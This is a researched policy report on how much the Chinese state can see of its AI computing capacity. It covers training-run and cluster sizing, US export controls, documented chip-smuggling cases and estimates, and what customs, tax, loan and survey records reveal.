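# What Beijing knows about China's AI compute: smuggled chips, grey markets and training abroad

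## AI compute, and what it means for a state to see it

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, or the amount of calculation done with them. Chinese developers buy chips through official channels, use chips that reached China in breach of US export rules, rent chips in other countries, and increasingly turn to Huawei, the telecoms company that makes the most powerful Chinese AI chips. The Chinese government would need to know a good deal about all four sources before it could measure or limit the training of the most capable models, whether to enforce its own rule or to keep an agreement with another country. What officials do know is hard to establish, because they publish rules and national totals but very few of the underlying records.

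### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, which consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. The usual reference chip is the H100, from the American company Nvidia. One multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Engineers rate hardware in FLOP per second (often written FLOPS) and measure the size of a computing job in total FLOP. Chinese statistics use the rate, which doesn't show how much calculation anyone has done. *名词解释*, a glossary from the Beijing city government (北京市人民政府), defines compute (*suanli*) as a capacity of data-centre servers and lists EFLOPS, or 10^18 operations per second, among its usual units. Other official figures use PFLOPS, each a thousandth of an EFLOPS.

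A training run adjusts a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts its training data well. About 10^26 FLOP is a reasonable marker for a frontier run, one large enough to produce a model near the best in the world. One H100 running at 40% of its top speed would take about 8,000 years to finish a run of that size.

Developers therefore spread the work over tens of thousands of chips, each holding part of the model or processing part of the data. After every step the chips exchange their results, and the next step has to wait for the exchange. Short, very fast links inside one building keep that wait small. Over hundreds of kilometres, links usually carry less and signals take longer, so expensive chips stand idle. This is why developers build clusters, thousands of accelerators in one hall or campus on a single high-speed network.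 Wang Yue of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, says in 聯合新聞網's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026) that a cluster's useful output depends on how engineers divide the task, congestion between chips, recovery from faults, and load balance. Distance makes a run more expensive but not impossible, and good enough fibre could let a developer run separate sites as one. The Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen is preparing a direct optical link of about 1,000 kilometres to Guizhou, according to HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年*.

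Chinese planners size clusters by the number of cards (accelerators). 联合早报's *中国拟有序部署十万卡级智算集群 加大国产晶片适配力度* reports a plan to build clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 cards and more, and HK01 describes the first 100,000-card cluster made up wholly of Chinese chips, which started work in Zhengzhou in 2026. Card counts are a poor guide to capacity because one chip may be several times as fast as another. Capacity can instead be measured in H100-equivalents, which are a cluster's total speed divided by the speed of one H100. US regulators use a related unit, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats TechCrunch's conversion of 12 million of these units to about 750 H100s. That is 16,000 units per chip, or roughly 10^15 operations per second on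 16-bit numbers. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each a third as fast as an H100, comes to some 33,000 H100-equivalents. This measure covers only peak arithmetic speed and leaves out memory and network speed, so two clusters with the same rating can differ widely in how well they train a large model.

### How big a frontier run is

The size of the cluster follows from a single division:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

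A training run of 10^26 FLOP completed in 90 days needs roughly 32,500 H100s. This assumes a peak speed of 0.99 × 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation (the share of peak speed that the chips sustain on useful work), so each chip contributes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, and an eight-chip server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and power conversion add about a tenth in an efficient building, which brings the total to about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, or some 45 megawatts for the cluster.

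| What changes | H100s needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (10^26 FLOP, 40% utilisation, 90 days) | 32,500 | 45 MW |
| Utilisation falls to 30% | 43,300 | 61 MW |
| Utilisation rises to 60% | 21,700 | 30 MW |
| The run lasts 180 days | 16,200 | 23 MW |
| The run is 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 4.5 MW |

Utilisation is the least certain of these inputs, since it depends on engineering that outsiders rarely see. Duration is partly a choice. A China Telecom manager quoted by HK01 expects a new 10,000-card cluster to cut the training of a trillion-parameter model from a year to about six months, so Chinese operators evidently consider runs much longer than 90 days. The building's power overhead affects the estimate less. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives an official 2025 average of 1.34 for the ratio of total power to the power that reaches the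 computers at China's largest sites, and at that ratio the same cluster would draw about 55 megawatts. These estimates cover only one final training run, and the experiments before it and the service to users afterwards need chips of their own.

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of AI compute at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to the industry ministry's chief engineer in 每经网's *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026). On paper that is about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, and the cluster in the worked example would account for 1.5% of them. An error of two or three per cent in the national count could therefore hide a frontier cluster. Such a cluster is far easier to find on the ground, where it is an industrial site with the electricity demand of a small town, than in the national totals.

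### US controls on chips for China

Chinese developers pursue chips by so many routes because of US export law. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began to require licences for sales to China of the most advanced accelerators and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules in October 2023, saying it aimed to limit China's access to chips "critical for military advantage". BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) then extended US jurisdiction over goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but BIS never enforced it. In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy, moving chips up to the level of Nvidia's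 H200, a successor of the H100, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). A day later the President put a 25% tariff on advanced chips that enter the United States on their way to foreign customers. Licence requirements already applied to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Since 19 November 2026 they have also covered chips for foreign data centres that give such companies large-scale remote access, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. This November rule is interim, and BIS is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). As of December 2026, a Chinese company can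 lawfully buy H200-class chips under an individual licence, is unlikely to get a licence for anything stronger, and faces a new barrier to renting chips abroad.

Despite these controls, China's leading laboratories still rely on Nvidia hardware to train their flagship models, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. The article also mentions several large clusters of smuggled chips inside China.

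### Seeing, metering and capping

Visibility means how much the state knows about the AI chips within its reach: how many there are, where they are, who controls them and what they are used for. This information comes from different sources and goes out of date at different rates. An import record may show how many chips crossed the border but be useless for locating them after the first resale. Control is harder to establish than ownership, because one company may own a chip, a second may run the building, and a third may rent the machine through an intermediary. Use is the hardest to establish, because a cluster can train a model one week and answer chatbot queries the next without any chips moving.

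Metering means measuring how much compute a user or training run consumes, and capping means enforcing an upper limit on that consumption. A state can have visibility, metering or capping without the other two. Suppose a city government's records list a hall with 20,000 H100s, its address and the company that controls it, but not what the chips are used for. If the company gives the whole hall to one training run, the run will reach 10^26 FLOP in about 146 days at 40% utilisation, and the city's records will be the same as if the chips were serving a shopping app.

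A cloud company that bills by the hour, by contrast, knows exactly how much compute it sold but might not know who used it. It would bill about 70 million H100-hours for the same run, but the customer on the invoice might be a shell for somebody else. A grid company could cap compute without knowing the number of chips or the identity of the tenant. Holding a site to 20 megawatts limits the operator to about 14,300 H100s, or some 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. The limit is loose, because the operator can install more efficient chips and get more calculation from the same electricity.

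China's own system also monitors more computing than it can control. The trial platform of the National Data Administration, the government's data agency, monitored 1,129 computing facilities at the end of 2025, Global Times reports, but it could dispatch jobs to only 110,000 PFLOPS of capacity, about 7% of the national total at the time. Even where officials can send jobs to a machine, they cannot necessarily stop the owner's jobs, as a cap on computing would require.

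### Who holds the records

Responsibility for AI compute in China lies with several bodies, each of which collects information for its own purposes.

| Body | Records | Question they bear on |
|---|---|---|
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning commission, with the National Data Administration under it | Siting of computing hubs; capacity on the data agency's monitoring platform | How many, where |
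| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Registrations of computing centres; telecoms and cloud licences | How many, where, under whose control |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator | Filings of generative AI services, 748 by the end of 2025 | For what use |
| Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) | Trade licences; Chinese companies' investments abroad | Under whose control |
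| General Administration of Customs | Import declarations | How many |
| National Energy Administration | Power projects and electricity supply | Where |
| Provincial and city governments | Project files, energy inspections, survey returns | Where, under whose control |

The entries for customs, MOFCOM and the energy regulator are inferences from their general duties, while the others are based on documents. Some of these documents set size thresholds low enough to cover any frontier cluster. 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025) passed MIIT's survey for 2024 on to companies in Shanghai. The survey required operators to register every computing centre above 100 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts, which is enough for about 200 H100s with their servers. The cluster in the worked example would fill more than 16,000 such racks. Shanghai also inspects the energy use of facilities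 above 800 racks, under 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展2026年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026).

Only one known exercise comes close to a national inventory of accelerators. In 2025 the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration ordered a survey of compute across the country. The Shanghai notice implementing it (上海市经济和信息化委员会, 2025) required operators to report the number of chips and the share of Chinese-made ones at every facility in operation, under construction or planned, as of midnight on 31 March 2025. Operators filled in the forms themselves, though the city promised to trace errors and hold companies to account for them. The fields named in the notice include neither the chips' models nor their import papers. The survey was also soon out of date. *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) gives MIIT's figure for the end of June 2025 as 788 EFLOPS,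 so nearly two-thirds of the capacity of mid-2026 was added after the survey.

Automated monitoring is meant to solve that problem. When the first ten provinces joined MIIT's China Computing Power Platform in August 2025, Zhu reported a plan to connect all 31 by 2028. 王 and 孙 (2026), in *工业和信息化部:全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作*, describe an MIIT notice that moved the deadline up to the end of 2026, and in September the ministry announced that all 31 had joined. The announcement also acknowledged earlier difficulties, which 林 (2026), in *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测*, says included an unclear picture of the country's basic stock of compute and monitoring that lagged behind events. CAICT's chief engineer, quoted by 每经网, now says that the stock "can" be ascertained, which leaves open whether anyone has finished counting it.

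The National Data Administration runs its own platform and publishes how much of the country's compute is connected to it. At the end of March 2026 the platform had connected 1.37 million of 1.88 million PFLOPS, about 72%, according to CGTN (2026). By late August the connected figure had reached 1.45 million, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026). That is about 66% of the June total of 2.185 million, and the true share was probably lower because the total had two more months to grow. The platform was connecting more compute, but total compute was growing faster. By these figures, roughly 735,000 PFLOPS was outside the platform, on paper enough for more than twenty runs of the size worked out above.

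No published source shows a single national inventory that lists accelerators by model, location and controller. Officials may have assembled one internally from the survey and the two platforms, but the figures they release are totals of processing speed, which don't show whether smuggled chips are included.

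## Smuggled and grey-market chips: the routes and the estimates

The evidence on smuggled chips comes mainly from court cases in the United States and Taiwan, trade data, and Chinese procurement and loan documents. These sources show much more about how chips leave the legal supply chain than about where they end up. Inside China the trade is more open than the word "smuggling" suggests. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, reports that Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips under US export controls. A trader in Shenzhen has good reason to hide his supplier from American investigators but much less reason to hide a sale from the Chinese tax office.

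### Third countries and shell buyers

Most of the large schemes known so far begin with a purchase that looks lawful. A company in Southeast Asia orders servers and presents itself as their final user. After the servers arrive, a broker repacks them and a freight company ships them to Hong Kong or mainland China.

The largest prosecution follows this pattern. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes an indictment accusing Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun of conspiring to send American-assembled servers to China. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates the indictment to March 2026. Prosecutors refer to the server maker only as "the U.S. Manufacturer", but Reuters reported that it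 is widely believed to be Super Micro Computer, a large American server company, which is not a defendant. Liaw co-founded the manufacturer and Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

Prosecutors say that a Southeast Asian company, unnamed in the indictment, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that the servers were repacked in unmarked boxes before going on to China. When the US Commerce Department came to inspect, Sun and another broker allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has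 not pleaded guilty, and Chang is a fugitive.

The plea is good evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how large it was. The intermediary bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, and prosecutors specifically trace to China about $510 million worth that went there in a few weeks of spring 2025. The indictment also alleges that the intermediary couldn't have used so many servers and that most of them went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth reached China.

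A smaller case in Taiwan involves newer chips. In August 2026 prosecutors in the port city of Keelung charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, over 130 servers built around the B300, one of Nvidia's most powerful accelerators, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Prosecutors believe that 74 of the servers reached China, and Taiwan's coast guard seized the other 56 in May, according to *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*, a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit. At the usual eight chips per server, those 74 would hold about 600 B300s. Taiwan has yet to align its export rules with Washington's, so prosecutors have had to rely on other laws and charged the manager with forgery and breach of trust. Nvidia disputes the case and says it found no sign that its employee knew of any diversion.

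Malaysia is harder to police because so much lawful trade passes through it. Super Micro's factories in Johor can produce 5,000 server racks a month, according to TrendForce (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Washington had asked the Malaysian government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. In June 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport stopped 72 AI servers worth $13 million that the exporter had declared as computer components. OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, gives the destination only as another Asian country, so it is unclear whether the seizure concerns China.

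Trade statistics suggest a much larger flow. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though part of it could arise because countries often record goods in transit differently. Since the larger figure is China's own, much of this hardware seems to have entered the country as declared imports, and Chinese customs officials had its value and country of dispatch.

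C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks through public records, identified 50 exports of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025 (C4ADS 2026). They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 per shipment on average, roughly the price of one eight-chip server. The count covers only shipments whose paperwork names the chips, so it documents the route but is almost no guide to the total volume.

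### Megaspeed and the Shanghai data centre

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that Alice Huang founded in 2023, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. According to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI, it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia's own catalogue of Megaspeed's sites accounted for about 86,000 of them. The other 50,000 or so could be in China, in storage, or at sites Nvidia didn't list. Reuters later found that Megaspeed had recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware, according to The Business Times' *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes*, though contracts don't always lead to deliveries.

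Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected it on site with the Singapore police in June 2025. The Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry. Washington put the company on a trade blacklist in November 2026, but has announced no charges. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

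Later that month Bloomberg traced restricted chips to a specific building in China, a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. Alice Huang has ties to several of its investors, and Megaspeed once used a rendering of the site to describe its largest data centre. Bloomberg's article, carried in The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, rests largely on Chinese documents:

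- Shanghai Shuoyao, a service provider to Megaspeed, pledged a GB300 NVL72 rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan from Shanghai Innovation Bank. Such a rack holds 72 of Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips and can weigh over 1,500 kilograms. The filing gave a serial number, and Bloomberg typed it into the manufacturer's public warranty database to confirm the model.
- Shanghai Kezhan described a server with Blackwell chips when it borrowed 90 million yuan from a leasing company that a Shanghai government agency wholly owns. It also disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips.
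- Shanghai Longjie, which shares a parent with Shuoyao, borrowed 200 million yuan against servers with Nvidia's earlier Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200.

According to a customs record, Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia in May 2025. The paperwork described the goods as "storage chassis", but the product code was for computing servers. Each unit cost $264,108, which is far too much for a chassis but about right for a Hopper server. At that price, the shipment contained about 40 machines.

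Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent hardware to the site, and nobody has explained how the GB300 rack got there. Blackwell chips could not lawfully go to China without a US licence, and it is unclear whether the Hopper servers had American approval. The known hardware is also a tiny part of a project that local media describe as designed for up to 800,000 servers. The case is still unusually direct evidence of official knowledge, because a company under a Shanghai government agency lent money against a chip that Washington bans, and other lenders reported similar collateral to regulators. It is not known whether anyone in a central ministry read those filings.

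### Universities and state institutes

Chinese public bodies publish their tenders, which makes them the most visible buyers of restricted chips. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* identifies at least 56 restricted chips, worth 11.94 million yuan ($1.7 million), in procurement contracts dated between 1 July 2025 and 15 January 2026. The chips were often part of larger orders for many products, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia goods.

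The sample is tiny, and some examples are weaker than others. Of the four that C4ADS prints, one is a tender that had not yet led to a purchase, one concerns networking equipment, and one concerns a facial-recognition server with no chip named. The fourth is an awarded contract for four A100s, which have been under US export controls since October 2022. The buyer was CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute.

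Other searches suggest that such purchases are routine. In 2024 C4ADS helped the New York Times go through more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers. Costello (2026), working for the commercial data firm WireScreen, analysed over 3,800 military and government records and mapped 374 companies in the supply network. WireScreen also found Tsinghua University awarding contracts for A100s, H100s and RTX 5090s, a gaming chip, as recently as May 2026. Four universities with military links bought Super Micro servers with restricted chips within a year, according to Reuters reporting in Capacity's *Chinese universities bought restricted AI servers* (2026). Restricted chips are easy to find in official records, but these records can't show how large the trade is, because the companies that train frontier models are mostly private and don't publish their purchases.

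### Resale, rental and repair

Private buyers go to traders. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces in July 2024, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to stock the chips, according to Epoch AI. One seller told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. Business grew after April 2025, when Washington began requiring licences for the H20, a weakened chip Nvidia designed for China. The Financial Times estimated that traders moved more than $1 billion of smuggled chips over the next three months. A single reseller, Gate of the Era, accounted for almost $400 million. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, which draws on the same reporting, describes a distributor who compared the trade to a seafood market and sellers who advertised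 H100s and H200s on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

There is much less evidence on rental and repair. An owner can rent out smuggled servers by the month, so the tenant's books show a service fee and no hardware. A buyer who sends a smuggled server back to its maker for repair risks exposing the supplier. Shuoyao advertised in Shanghai for engineers to work on H100s and H200s, which suggests that some operators do repairs in-house. Failed chips also complicate any count, since a server stripped for parts to keep others running stays on the books after it stops computing.

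### Chips bought before each rule

Many of the restricted chips in China were imported legally. Each time the US tightened its controls, Chinese companies had already lawfully bought the newly restricted models, and companies that expected a new rule had good reason to buy early. By Epoch AI's count, almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to around 220,000 H100s, arrived between the chip's launch in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025. An earlier Epoch AI article cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about one million processors to China in 2024, most of them weakened versions.

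These stockpiles make procurement records hard to interpret. The A100s in CAICT's contract could have come from a warehouse that a distributor filled before October 2022, or from a smuggler last year. Only the import date would show which, and contracts rarely give it. The dispute over DeepSeek's chips involves the same ambiguity. The distinction hardly matters to a Chinese official who wants to know how much compute exists, but an official who had to certify to Washington that a cluster was lawful would need to make it.

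### How many smuggled chips there are

Gregory Allen told the science committee of the US House of Representatives that there is no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023. By mid-2024 journalists had spoken to eight networks, each with evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. The first widely used estimate came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Server listings had an average stock of around 1,200 processors, and card listings around 400. That implied about 100,000 H100s on offer in December 2024, though CNAS called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Its model estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled during 2024 (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025), with a median of about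 140,000.

Epoch AI estimated the flow of smuggled chips from both the exporting and receiving ends. On the export side, it added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of that total. Epoch then reduced the figure because some allegations may be false and some chips, possibly including all of Megaspeed's, may never have reached China. Finally, it scaled the result up for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators have found about a quarter of the trade. This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

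On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of traders by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 traders, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate from this side was 700,000.

Both methods are very sensitive to their inputs. If 130,000 H100-equivalents from the publicly known cases reached China, the true total would be about 160,000 at an 80% detection rate and 1.3 million at a 10% rate. Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips, so Epoch based its central estimate of the rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The trader model gives fewer than 8,000 chips for 2024 with its lowest inputs and 1.8 million with its highest.

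Epoch then ran simulations that repeatedly drew from both results and averaged the draws, giving more weight to the export side. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging makes the range narrower than either method gives alone, but this added precision is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. The methods share some evidence, because the same chips, and in some cases the same brokers, appear in both.

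| H100-equivalents smuggled (90% range) | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| In 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Total to end of 2025 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million), ChinaTalk | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Epoch's estimate is higher mainly because it assumes smugglers dealt in newer, faster chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, uses the same unit, so the figures are comparable. But their broad agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch modelled its trader method on CNAS's.

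Epoch's numbers imply that China had bought legally or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and had about 1.9 million including smuggled chips. The government's own total for that date works out at roughly 1.6 million, so it may be counting much of the smuggled stock without saying so. The two counts may instead differ in which older chips they include, and the margins of error are wide enough for either explanation. Even Epoch's lower bound of 290,000 for the smuggled stock would fill nearly nine clusters of the size that a frontier run needs, though the chips are scattered among many owners. Some owners plan to gather them into large sites. Quartz reports that companies want to install 115,000 restricted chips in western China.

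### The paper trail inside China

A smuggled server that enters normal commerce in China generates ordinary business records. Published cases confirm some of the records below, and the rest are inferences from commercial practice and Chinese tax rules.

| Stage | Record it would normally leave | Who holds it | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Import declaration; air waybill | Customs; airline or freight agent | Kezhan's "storage chassis" |
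| Sale by a trader | Contract, tax invoice, bank transfer | Buyer and seller; tax authority; banks | Sale contracts seen by journalists |
| Purchase by a public body | Tender and award notices | Buyer; procurement website; finance department | CAICT's A100s |
| Loan or lease | Description of the collateral, sometimes a serial number | Lender; registry of pledged assets | Shuoyao's GB300 rack |
| Installation | Asset ledger, tax deductions, survey return | Operator; tax authority; city government | None |
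| Rental | Service contract, invoice, usage logs | Operator and tenant; tax authority | None |
| Repair | Work order, invoice for parts | Owner and repairer; tax authority | None |

Tax invoices are potentially the most useful of these records, because they can be used to trace a chip from one owner to the next. Chinese companies pay 13% value-added tax on equipment and can usually deduct it from their own tax bill, but only with a valid invoice. On a server priced at 2 million yuan before tax, the deduction is worth 260,000 yuan. A legitimate buyer therefore has a strong reason to insist on an invoice, even if the seller would prefer to leave no record. The tax authority's system receives the names of both parties, a description of the goods and the price.

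The description is the weak point, because a trader can write "server" and omit the chip, much as the papers for Kezhan's shipment described servers as chassis. The price is still a strong clue, since few ordinary servers cost 2 million yuan. But tax inspectors look for unpaid tax, so they have no reason to pursue a sale of smuggled chips that was correctly taxed. Cash sales and barter between traders would also leave gaps in the records.

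Serial numbers would close most of these gaps. Bloomberg's reporters used a single serial number from a loan filing to identify an exact model. A ministry with access to customs, tax and loan records could do the same on a much larger scale if those records included the numbers. Kezhan's filing for its 32 H200 servers omitted them.

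## Customs records and port inspections

Nearly every foreign accelerator now in China crossed the country's customs border, including those shipped there in breach of American rules, so customs had a chance to record most of them. The individual records are confidential, but the rules for filling them in are public.

### What an import declaration contains

An importer, or a broker acting for it, files each declaration electronically under customs Order 277, in force since May 2025. The form has 49 fields, which the customs administration explained one by one in its Announcement No. 18 of 2019, and a 2026 notice from Haikou customs still refers importers to those instructions. These fields bear most directly on AI hardware:

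| Field | What the importer enters | How it helps to find accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Commodity code | Eight digits from the tariff and two for supervision | Narrows a search to computers, parts or chips |
| Name and specification | Chinese trade name and model | May name the H100 outright |
| Quantity and price | Units, unit price, total | AI servers cost far more than ordinary ones |
| Weight | Gross and net, in kilograms | Gives a price per kilogram |
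| Origin and dispatch | Country of manufacture; country the goods came from | Shows part of the route |
| Importer and end user | Names and company codes | Identifies the first holder |
| Destination | County or district | Shows where the goods first went |

The end-user field does not always identify who will use the goods. An importer enters the final user if it knows one, but a company that imports goods on its own account also counts as the user, so a trader buying for stock can truthfully enter its own name.

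The form does not identify individual servers. Importers must give a car's vehicle identification and engine numbers, but the instructions don't require anything similar for computers. An importer can list ten identical servers on one line, with a quantity of ten.

Customs has begun to ask importers for more detail earlier. In one pilot scheme, importers can collect goods from the port after a short first declaration and have 14 days from arrival to complete the rest. The General Administration of Customs' *海关总署公告2025年第44号* (2025) requires that first declaration to include the model and the full ten-digit commodity code, of which only six digits were previously needed. It also lets customs set minimum entries for particular goods.

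### Why import totals do not give a chip count

The first six digits of the customs code follow the Harmonized System, an international classification that sorts goods by type, not computing speed. Heading 8471 covers computers and their units, 8473 covers parts for them, and 8542 covers integrated circuits. A server with eight H100s therefore falls under the same heading as an ordinary web server, 8471. Accelerators can also arrive as separate cards or bare chips, so they are spread over several headings.

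The published totals for the number and value of imported servers don't show how many are AI servers, because the answer depends on the price of the ordinary ones. Suppose China imports 10,000 servers worth $500 million in one month, and an AI server costs $264,000, about the price in the Kezhan shipment. If an ordinary server costs $10,000, about 1,575 of the imports are AI servers, with some 12,600 chips. If an ordinary server costs $30,000, only about 850 are AI servers, with 6,800 chips.

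Lawful imports of weaker chips will make the customs records even harder to interpret. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with US rules, for over $35 billion, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At nearly $12,000 each, these cards would add large sums to the same few customs headings.

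Customs officers hold the separate lines of every declaration, so they don't have to work from totals. They could presumably also use the two supervisory digits to give AI servers their own code.

### What Chinese law means by smuggling

American prosecutors use the word "smuggling" for exports that break American law. China's Customs Law defines it as evading customs supervision to avoid tax or get around a Chinese ban or restriction. A customs textbook from Tsinghua University Press lists non-declaration, false declaration and concealment among the methods. A foreign export ban is not a Chinese restriction, so a company that imports H100s from Malaysia, describes them correctly and pays the tax has not smuggled them under Chinese law, even if the seller misled American authorities.

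Customs had done little to stop chip imports as long as importers paid the duties, according to the Financial Times' *China launches customs crackdown on Nvidia AI chips*, published in October 2025. Unpaid tax also gives officers a reason to act. Computers generally enter China free of tariffs, but the importer owes 13% value-added tax, which on a $264,108 server comes to about $34,300, or some 230,000 yuan. In 2014, China's highest court and prosecutors set the threshold for criminal smuggling of ordinary goods at 100,000 yuan of evaded tax for a person and 200,000 for a company, so one undeclared server at this price exceeds both.

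The table applies these rules to four shipments. The last column is an inference from the statute and not from court decisions.

| Shipment | US export rules | Chinese customs law |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers, correctly declared, tax paid | Breach | Not smuggling |
| The same servers declared as cheap parts at a low price | Breach | Smuggling, because the importer evades tax |
| The same servers under a false name but at their full price | Breach | False declaration; smuggling only if it also evades a Chinese restriction |
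| H200 servers with a US licence but no approval from Beijing | Lawful | Customs can refuse entry; disguising them may be smuggling |

Kezhan's "storage chassis" resemble the third case. The false name may therefore have cost the Chinese treasury nothing.

The fourth case is uncertain because Beijing has mostly communicated its limits on Nvidia chips to companies through unpublished instructions. China's trade law provides for published catalogues of prohibited and restricted goods, and it is unclear whether an oral instruction to customs has the same legal force.

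### The port inspections of 2025

In mid-September 2025 the CAC told large technology companies to stop ordering Nvidia chips, and customs began to back up that instruction at the border. Three people told the Financial Times that teams of officers had gone to major ports over the previous few weeks to check semiconductor shipments. The officers first looked for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US rules. One person said the checks had since widened to all advanced chips, partly to catch those that breached US controls. Two said some officials were also looking for false declarations in past imports.

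Customs did not respond to the newspaper or Reuters, according to The Standard's *China tightens checks on Nvidia AI chips at major ports*, and Nvidia declined to comment. Reports of the inspections rely on one newspaper's unnamed sources, and nobody has published a count of the chips officers stopped.

The same newspaper linked the campaign to a customs investigation of Tower Research Capital, a New York trading firm, over $17 million worth of hardware at the Shanghai Futures Exchange. Investigators wanted to know whether the processors and network equipment in the server room matched the firm's declaration, according to Tom's Hardware's *New York firm faces China investigation over $17M advanced trading hardware smuggling*. They seized nothing but told Tower to leave the machines in place. The case shows that customs can check installed equipment against its declaration after it leaves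 the port, but not that it does so often. The target was also a foreign company in a sensitive market.

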